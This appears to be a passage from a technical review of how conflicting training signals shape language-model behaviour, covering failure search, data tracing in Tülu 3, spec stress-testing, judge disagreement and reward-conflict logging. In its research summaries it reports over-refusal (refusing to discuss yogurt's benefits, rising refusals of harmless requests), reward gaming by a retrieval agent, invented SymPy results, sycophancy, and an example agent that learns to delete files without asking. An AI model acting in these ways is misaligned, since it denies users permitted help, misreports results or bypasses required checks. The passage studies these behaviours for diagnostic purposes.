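These percentages come from a search for prompts that make the model fail, so they don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5's 100% for refusals means that it refused all 75 of the harmless prompts the search ended with. At the typical settings, the search would have tried between 27,000 and 81,000 prompts to find those 75, which are about 0.1–0.3% of the prompts tried.

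Comparisons between models also need care because the attributes came from Tülu 3's own training prompts, which may have made that model's faults easier to find. Anthropic similarly warns that a model's lower rate in its own audits may only mean that the search missed the prompts most likely to make that model fail.

The failures were repeatable, though. When the researchers made 20 small variations of each of the top 45 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each variation, the models' failure rates were usually still in the tens of per cent. Adding the system prompts that Anthropic publishes for Claude greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

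### TURF and the faults it traced in Tülu 3

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), searches the training data for the source of a failure. A language model first lists ten short attributes for every training prompt and response, and the tool sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. Given a bad answer, TURF picks out the attribute most responsible for the failure and retrieves the 1,000 most similar response attributes. It then counts the kinds of prompt those responses came from. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

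This requires access to the data, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose developers released all of it. Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code nobody asked for. TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches came from formally worded prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

The count isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the whole dataset, so a very common feature could score highly without being the trigger. Changing the prompts gives stronger evidence. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, prompts often use LaTeX, a typesetting language, and 65% of responses use SymPy, a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it makes up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to questions from another mathematics dataset, SymPy use rose by 50% and accuracy fell.

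In a second test, researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not had this training, barely changed. A benchmark score can therefore depend partly on whether the question format matches a training set.

### Removing or balancing the data

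The clearest causal evidence comes from retraining. Tülu 3's training data include about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to reject false premises. Roughly 250 of them are about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true premises in this format, denying that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Murray and colleagues trained new models, varying the number of these rejections and the number of added examples that normally answered invention questions with true premises. Removing rejections or adding normal answers made the models deny fewer true facts. All the models still rejected false premises more than 90% of the time, so the correction weakened the intended behaviour only slightly. Leaving out the whole 11,000-prompt dataset also reduced the denials, which suggests that its other examples had made the model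 more inclined to contradict people in general.

The result was clearer for a harmless habit, Tülu 3's tendency to end two-part mathematics solutions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase accompanies 93% of such problems in its training data. Models trained without the phrase never used it, and models trained on intermediate mixtures used it at intermediate rates.

These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. To study later training, the researchers compared the public versions of Tülu 3 released after the demonstration, preference and verifier-reward stages. They tracked three habits, including unusually short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits grew stronger at some stages and weaker at others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but none disappeared. The invented SymPy results also persisted through reinforcement learning on mathematics, even though they were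 often wrong.

### Stress-testing a written specification

Written rules can also leave boundaries unclear. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (October 2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such gaps by generating questions in which two reasonable values conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a question that forces a trade-off, then two versions in which the user already leans towards one side. This gave more than 410,000 questions. In one, a manager about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that cloud computing will halve costs.

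Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale for each question and value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose the value to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and placed every answer on it. The disagreement score for question $x$ is

$$D(x)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\text{std}\big(r_1^{v},\dots,r_{12}^{v}\big)$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$. Within a subset of about 300,000 sufficiently different questions, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

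The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Spec and voted on each answer. In the table, an answer counts as flagged if the majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers a sample of 1,000 questions.

| Judges' verdict on the five answers | Random questions | High disagreement, all 12 models | High disagreement, OpenAI models |
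|---|---|---|---|
| None flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Among the cases where OpenAI's models disagreed, the share in which all five answers were flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of faults in the Spec, because five very different answers should include an acceptable one if any exists.

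The figures support a weaker conclusion. Among questions with at least one flagged answer, all five answers were flagged 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% of the time where OpenAI's models disagreed. Total failure was more common where the models disagreed mostly because failures of any kind were more common there. Harder questions could explain that, even without a contradiction in the Spec.

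Reading individual cases revealed contradictions. Under the Spec, models should assume good intentions and also avoid enabling harm, but it doesn't specify what to do when information has both research and dangerous uses.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining and other parts of training also make models differ, so gaps in a specification may not be the only cause. The OpenAI models were also trained at different times, and the Spec changed in between. Disagreement between models shows that sharing a specification did not give them the same behaviour, but it does not show that any one of them is inconsistent.

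### Judges who read the same rules differently

The three judges often disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of answers, but much of that agreement could arise by chance. Judges who each flagged 40% of answers at random would agree $0.4^2+0.6^2=52\%$ of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

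$$\kappa=\frac{0.722-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx0.42$$

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Raw agreement is even more misleading when one verdict is much more common than the others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this with judges that called nearly everything safe.

Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the rules. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer listed other topics accurately. o3 marked the answer as compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy.

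Models judging the same conversation can disagree even about a single rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five open models judge conversations against 56 rules, one rule at a time. The rules were adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of them, the models' verdicts were split on more than half of the conversations. On the five most disputed rules, telling every model to use the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement.

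The same judge can also give conflicting verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six models a simplified Model Spec of 57 rules, either all at once or one rule at a time. In one case, an assistant had told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a breach when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but none when it saw all 57 rules.

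Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a significant shift of this kind, nearly always towards leniency in the full set. Liao and colleagues also found that the verdict on a whole ruleset contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with 57. Part of that increase comes simply from having more rules, because one false alarm on any rule is enough to create a contradiction. A judge with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each rule would raise at least one in 44% of conversations with 57 rules.

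*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compliance tests add a short rubric for each prompt to the full Spec because this made grading more accurate. In training, the same written rule can therefore produce different rewards depending on how developers present it to the grader.

Liao and colleagues cut a judge's contradiction rate from 71% to 38% by retraining it. They also reduced the contradictions by rewriting the rules without changing the judge. Both of the rewritten rulesets they tested stated which rules take priority. The contradictions therefore seem to come partly from the judges' reasoning and partly from the rules.

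### A failure to learn, or a boundary that nobody marked

A model that behaves one way in some cases and another way in others may have failed to learn the intended principle, or it may have responded reasonably to data that didn't show where one behaviour should stop and the other begin.

Tülu 3's invention examples are good evidence for the second reading. All of the roughly 250 examples fit both "contradict the user when the claim is false" and "contradict the user when asked about an invention". After invention questions with true claims were added, only the first rule fit all the examples, and false denials became rarer. Using a larger model did not solve the problem either. Murray and colleagues compared Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same demonstrations, and every size had learned the unintended patterns they measured.

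Two other results support this. *Connect the Dots* (2026) proves, for a toy problem with two actions, that reinforcement learning produces a policy that responds to context if the training tasks are balanced enough, and a fixed preference for one action if they are not. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with documents that specify how to classify borderline cases. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. The models hadn't changed, so the short definitions must have caused much of the disagreement. But GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT model they tested, still disagreed far more often than the larger ones, so some models can't apply a boundary even when the text defines it.

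There are also good reasons to accept the first reading. Tülu 3's other training gave it many reasons to answer true questions normally, and a person shown the invention examples would be unlikely to conclude that nobody invented anything. Haiku's change in behaviour between "is it correct" and "is it true" doesn't match any distinction a developer could have intended. Using a surface cue may be a reasonable way to reduce the training loss, but it is a poor inference for a model that knows the facts.

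The Tülu 3 ablations can't fully show whether extra examples teach the model the principle or only correct its answers to one question format. A sharper test would add true invention questions to the training data, then ask the model who wrote a book or what two numbers add up to. If the false denials disappeared on those questions too, the model could learn the principle once the training data made it clear. If they disappeared only for inventions, the model had learned another surface rule. Murray and colleagues report no such test.

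A model's answers may also vary because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference, so researchers need to check whether the answers contradict each other. For *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both explanations and sampled 20 answers to each. A judge sorted the answers into incompatible positions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow data were less consistent, and one trained on insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was.

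In a small trial, mixing ordinary data into two of the narrow datasets restored consistency, which again suggests that the data caused the inconsistency. However, the two least consistent models had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so a general loss of ability may explain part of their results.

Resampling one prompt would not reveal Haiku's fault, because the model answers "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" every time. Finding cue-dependent behaviour requires changing the wording while keeping the meaning. Graham and colleagues did this on a small scale, with 20 factual questions each framed three ways, and the narrowly fine-tuned models again did poorly.

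A model can answer consistently even when its instructions are unclear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models tasks with missing details. On one benchmark, all ten programs that a model wrote for a task behaved identically in 50–73% of cases, so the models often settled on one interpretation without any sign that others existed. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners split between two coherent readings when the grading rules for a Thai law exam didn't cover a point. None of the 26 language models that graded the same answers reproduced the minority reading.

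People can therefore provide evidence that models can't about whether the rules or examples set a clear boundary. If careful readers given the same material also disagree on new cases, the boundary was missing, but if they agree and the model doesn't, the model failed to learn it. This test works only if the readers follow the text, and they may not. When Berlin and Swanda gave three people and three models the same detailed definition of non-violent crime, the people failed to agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations and the models on 84.

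## How developers can find out which signal prevailed

Developers can seldom tell from a trained model's behaviour which signal produced it, because several signals may have favoured the same outputs. The table lists ways to find out, in the order developers can use them. The first two can be used before training and the third during it.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
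| Rank agreement between channels | Several outputs per prompt, scored under every channel | Sampling and scoring | Faults that the scorers share |
| Disagreement between policy and reward model | The starting model's log-probabilities and the reward model's scores | Human labels for the selected prompts | Errors on which the two agree |
| Separate reward logs | Raw scores and a detector for each behaviour | Storage and extra grading | Behaviours nobody named |
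| Retraining without a channel | The whole training pipeline | At least one run per channel | Interactions between channels |
| Held-out conflict prompts | Prompts on which the channels disagree | Writing and labelling the prompts | Conduct that changes when the model recognises a test |
| Comparing stated rules with conduct | A second model to write or predict test cases | Model calls | Vague rules and rare behaviour |
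| Tracing behaviour to data | The training data and the model's weights | Scoring the data, then retraining to confirm | Causes spread thinly over the data |

### Scoring the same outputs under every channel

Before training, developers can sample several outputs per prompt from the starting model and score each one under every channel. A language model grader can score outputs against a written rule. For demonstrations, an output's average log-probability per token under the fine-tuned model is a workable substitute for a score. The agreement between two channels is the share of output pairs that they rank in the same order. Developers should count ties separately, because a pass/fail verifier gives many pairs the same score.

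Lee and colleagues published measurements of this kind in October 2026. They scored the answers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained on demonstrations but not yet on any of the rewards. Chance agreement is 50%.

| Dataset | Reward models compared | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
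| BeaverTails (dialogue) | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF (dialogue) | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
| Reddit posts (summaries) | A second quality model, faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

In dialogue, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models disagreed on about three-quarters of the pairs. In summarisation, the two rewards' scores were nearly unrelated. When Lee and colleagues trained a model on the two summarisation rewards, with the weights stated in its prompt, it gave nearly the same summaries whatever the weights were.

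Both outputs in a pair should answer the same prompt. Otherwise the two scores can disagree because one request is more dangerous than the other, and training can't favor one output over another when they answer different prompts. The paper doesn't specify whether the outputs in its pairs shared a prompt.

Low agreement can also come from a bad scorer. On HH-RLHF, policies trained mostly for harmlessness refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training rewarded such refusals, while a different harmlessness scorer penalised them. Scoring each channel with two separately trained scorers can expose this kind of fault, unless both have it.

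An average can also hide conflicts that occur only on some prompts, as with the uneven preference for agreeable answers that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured. Agreement figures are therefore more useful when developers break them down by prompt type.

The open-source library *reward-lens* (2026) looks for conflicts between reward terms inside a reward model. For each term, it averages the difference in the network's activations between preferred and rejected answers, which gives a direction. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two terms' directions and classes the terms as aligned if the cosine is above 0.5 and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Because each direction is an average over prompts, this method can miss conflicts that occur only on some prompts.

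### Predicting which objectives will conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez (September 2026) tested whether measurements made before training predict its outcome in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on helpfulness and a second objective, using a variant of direct preference optimisation that learns from helpfulness comparisons. A reward model for the second objective adjusts those comparisons according to a chosen weight.

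They first measured the conflict rate, the share of labelled pairs for which the better response depends on which of the two objectives is used. They then had the starting model answer 400 prompts once each and calculated the correlation between its scores on the two objectives.

| Second objective | Labels from | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
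| Correctness | People | 2.7% | 0.98 | 5 of 5 |
| Coherence | People | 6.7% | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity | People | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | 22.6% | −0.16 | 1 of 6 |
| Shorter answers | People | 77.4% | 0.16 | 0 of 6 |
| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 16.4% | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 18.1% | 0.85 | 0 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0 of 5 |

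The last column seems to leave out very small gains, since both averages also rose at a few other weights.

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work for data labelled by people and fail for data labelled by GPT-4. The correlation clearly failed on the GPT-4 data, but the conflict rate did better. It was 16–19% for the GPT-4 pairs, close to the rate for complexity, which also rarely improved together with helpfulness. The correlation may have failed because it compares answers to different prompts, so it can be high merely because some prompts are easier to answer well. Under the covariance rule, these differences between prompts don't affect training.

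Part of the failure came from how the models generated text. Models trained on the GPT-4 labels wrote long, repetitive answers, averaging up to about 970 words. When the researchers regenerated the answers with controls on repetition, both average scores beat the starting model's at every weight for honesty and instruction following. Truthfulness still scored below the starting model. A developer who looked only at the first scores would have blamed conflicting objectives for a failure that was partly caused by decoding.

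The researchers also retrained the second objective's reward model on either only the conflicting pairs or only the non-conflicting pairs, keeping the helpfulness comparisons the same. The table shows the results for instruction following with a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness.

| Pairs used for the second reward model | Helpfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, for comparison | 0.432 | 0.509 |
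| Non-conflicting only | 0.458 | 0.486 |
| Conflicting only | 0.430 | 0.522 |

The choice of pairs changed which objective gained. But the conflicting set was also much smaller, about a sixth of the data, and each model was trained with only one random seed.

Deleting conflicting comparisons can make training worse. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) replaced conflicting comparisons with an equal number of non-conflicting ones, and average reward fell in all nine settings tested.

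### Where the policy and the reward model disagree

Since the starting model's probabilities reflect its demonstrations, comparing them with a reward model's scores shows where reinforcement learning is likely to override earlier training. In December 2025, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, built a framework on this comparison. The starting model writes $N$ answers to each prompt, and the first score compares the two rankings of those answers:

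$$K(x)=\frac{C-D}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the policy and the reward model rank in the same order, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. The second score applies to a single answer:

$$\text{PACS}(x,y)=\left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

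The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ come from the answers to the same prompt. If the reward model puts an answer 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the policy puts it 1 below its own, the score is 2.5.

The framework selects prompts with a low $K$ and a high average PACS, and people label the answers. Developers then retrain the reward model on those labels and use it to train the policy. The strictest threshold in the safety experiment was an average PACS of 1.6. Algebraically, a prompt can exceed that only if the correlation between reward and log-probability is below about −0.28, so this threshold selects only prompts on which the two oppose each other.

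To test this, Liu and colleagues gave both models incomplete knowledge. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy learned about seven categories of harm and a 1-billion-parameter reward model learned about eight, with only one category in common. A second experiment used a similar setup for helpfulness. A stronger reward model replaced human labellers and also graded the results, with eight answers sampled per prompt.

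| Training | Harm score (lower is safer) | Helpfulness score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| With labels for random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| With labels for high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Results were similar when GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the gain doesn't depend on using one model for both jobs. Results were best at the strictest thresholds, which Liu and colleagues attribute to more extreme conflicts. However, the random samples, cut to the same size, also gave better results at those thresholds, so conflict can't be the whole reason.

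The method has two weaknesses. It uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer, so a low value can reflect the answer's length rather than a poor fit with the policy. It also treats agreement as low-risk, so it may not select a prompt where the demonstrations and the reward model both favour flattery.

### Logging each reward during training

Measurements made before training go out of date as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues, who developed GD²PO, tracked how often rewards conflicted during training. Conflicts came early and soon declined with some starting models, but lasted longer or peaked later with others. The rewards for helpfulness and safety conflicted throughout training.

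Developers can log every reward for each answer before weighting, the spread of each reward among answers to the same prompt, and the answer's final advantage. They can also record whether the answer shows each behaviour they care about. For each prompt, they can then calculate the weighted covariance of each reward with each behaviour across the answers, and average the results over prompts.

Suppose a written rule requires a coding agent to ask before deleting files, and the agent asks in half of its attempts. Users dislike the interruption, so the preference model gives those attempts lower scores. Asking doesn't affect whether the code passes its tests.

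| Channel | Weighted score when the agent asks, minus when it doesn't | Weighted covariance with asking |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Rule grader | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Verifier | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The total covariance is negative, so asking becomes rarer. The total reward still rises, because the covariance of the total reward with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Suppose that the verifier has a weight of 1 and half the attempts pass at the start. For the idealised policy without a KL penalty, training then goes as follows, where $\eta t$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps:

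| $\eta t$ | Tests passed | Agent asks first | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 99% | 45% | 0.98 |
| 55 | 100% | 10% | 1.00 |

The separate log shows the rule grader's average score falling while the preference model's rises, which a developer who watched only the total would miss. The covariances explain why this happens. To stop the decline, the developer could cut the preference model's weight by more than a quarter or raise the rule grader's weight by more than a third.

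A covariance this small is hard to measure. In this example, −0.01 is two standard errors from zero only after about 2,500 answers, or about five training steps with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt. GRPO rescales rewards, so developers who use it should also calculate the covariance with the final advantage.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how engineers operate reinforcement learning systems, describes two problems that a log should make visible. A verifier may crash or lose its connection, so a failed check does not always mean the answer was wrong. Quick tasks can also make up more of the training data than developers planned, even when the system sends out tasks in the right proportions.

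The survey also describes an agent that was rewarded for mentioning retrieved items and learned to make one search, copy an item into its answer and stop. A covariance log would have shown this only if it included the number of searches. Developers can find behaviours to add to the log by comparing paired outputs, as OpenAI did with the goblins, or by searching for failures with a tool like SURF.

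### Retraining without one channel

The most direct way to test whether a channel won is to retrain the model without it. In the file-deletion example, at $\eta t=5$, the idealised agent asks in 45% of attempts. It would ask in 65% if trained without the preference model, in 31% without the rule grader, and still in 45% without the verifier.

Removing the verifier could give a misleading result with GRPO, which divides by the spread in the total reward. That spread is about 0.5, and nearly all of it comes from the verifier. If the other two scores depend only on asking, the spread without the verifier is 0.02. Dividing by this smaller number makes the push against asking 25 times as strong, so a developer might conclude that the verifier had been helping to maintain the behaviour. A better control shuffles the verifier's scores among answers to the same prompt, which preserves the spread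 but removes the link between each answer and its score.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used a similar control for training data. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to respond to one nonsense word with another, first from a few demonstrations and then from a bonus reward on some of its answers. Retraining without the answers that had earned the bonus cut the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points across three random seeds. Removing the same number of other answers made no difference.

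In Nautiyal's main experiment, three runs that differed only in their seed ended with the behaviour at rates of 100%, 40% and 70%. A single run with a channel could therefore differ greatly from a single run without it by chance.

Repeated runs are practical for small models. Lee and colleagues used about 102 GPU-hours for eleven training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, or about nine hours per run. A study of four channels would need one version with all four and four versions that each leave one out. With three seeds per version, that would take about 140 GPU-hours at the same rate. Testing all 16 combinations with three seeds each would take about 445 GPU-hours and would also reveal interactions between channels. For their largest models, companies would probably have to use smaller stand-ins, in which a conflict may turn out differently.

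Developers can compare saved versions of a model from each training stage without retraining it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) did this for sycophancy in three open model families, using three tests. After learning from demonstrations, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The paper concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

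The study's figures make it hard to blame sycophancy on one stage. On a test of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, all three families were more sycophantic before the demonstrations than after them. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during the verifier stage, after preference training had ended. The study doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, which concerned a reward based on users' own ratings. Saved versions of a model show when a behaviour appeared, but not whether a later stage kept it from fading.

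### Conflict prompts and stated rules

The training signals may agree on most ordinary test prompts, so developers need a separate set of prompts on which the signals disagree, and they must keep it out of training. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports results on such a set for helpfulness and honesty. Ordinary direct preference optimisation on both objectives lowered the helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and the honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. A method that gave each objective its own output layer raised both scores slightly. Training on contradictory signals can therefore make a model worse by both standards, in which case neither signal prevails.

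Each prompt on which the training signals conflict should be paired with a similar prompt on which they agree, as in Shen's paired permission tests, so that developers can rule out general caution as the explanation for the model's response. A model may also recognise an artificial test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Tests made by changing one detail of a real conversation are harder to recognise, and developers can compare the results with a sample of ordinary traffic.

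Another test compares the model's behavior with the rule it says it follows. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model how it handles various kinds of requests, such as those that encourage discrimination. A second model read each stated rule and wrote two requests, one that Llama would refuse if it followed the rule and one that it would answer. Llama refused only 36% of the requests it should have refused under its own rule.

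Self-CTRL is a method for closing this gap by rewarding consistency between the stated rule and the conduct. Training only the stated rules raised the 36% to 92%, because the new rules described the model's actual conduct better. Training only the conduct raised it to 62% and cut the success rate of attacks on a standard safety benchmark from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

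The figure from before this training is the most useful for an audit. It shows whether the model's answers follow a rule it has learned to state. Where they don't, the figure doesn't show which other channel prevailed.

Pres and colleagues describe several ways in which the consistency score can mislead. A model can earn a high score with a rule as vague as "be safe". One model, Qwen3-8B, complied so readily that the training prompts never tested where it should start refusing. Rare behaviours may also be missing from the samples. The model being trained also judged its own behaviour, so if it misread the rule, the mistake could affect both how it behaved and how it judged that behaviour.

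### Tracing a behaviour to training data

TURF works from the text of the training data, while other methods use the network's gradients or activations. Gradient methods estimate how far each training example pushed the weights towards a behaviour. Probe methods find a direction in the activations that corresponds to the behaviour and score each example against it. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple probes performed about as well as the gradient-based methods it tested and ran more than ten times faster.

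During preference training, the open model OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests that it had previously refused. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company Goodfire used probes to find the examples responsible, and retraining without them reduced the behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 examples cut harmful compliance by 63%. That paper applied the same method to sycophancy and found no reduction even after removing 60,000 examples, which suggests that the cause was spread across the data.

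Other tests have been even less encouraging. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared probes, gradient methods and language model graders as ways to choose which training data to remove. On most behaviours, none beat removing data at random. Removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents in the full dataset contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern".

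Nautiyal's experiment shows how a tracing method can seem to work when it doesn't. Gradient methods picked out the answers that had earned the bonus more than four times as often as expected by chance. But ranking training steps by gradient size, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The methods had mostly found the steps at which the model learned anything. When Nautiyal scored individual answers, the results changed between seeds and even between fresh samples from the same model. Developers should therefore treat a list of suspect examples as a hypothesis and test it by retraining without those examples and comparing the result with that of removing random examples.

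### A specimen record

When developers find a conflict, they can record it and the outcome they want. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* distinguishes trade-offs, in which objectives compete, from vetoes, in which one constraint overrides the others. The record should state which applies, because a weighted sum suits only trade-offs. This invented record covers the agent that should ask before deleting files.

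| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required behaviour | Ask the user before deleting files |
| Channel in favour | Written rule, through a grader |
| Channel against | Preference model |
| Channel with no effect | Test suite |
| Evidence of conflict | Weighted covariances of +0.03, −0.04 and 0 |
| Priority | Veto: the rule outranks user approval |
| Method | An attempt that deletes files without permission earns no reward from any channel |
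| Warning sign | Negative covariance between asking and the final advantage over 2,500 answers |
| Test after training | 200 held-out deletion tasks, each paired with one in which the user has already given permission |
| Causal check | Three small-model runs with the preference scores shuffled, and three without shuffling |
| Accepted cost | More interruptions and lower user ratings |
| Review | The reward team, whenever a reward, weight or grader changes |
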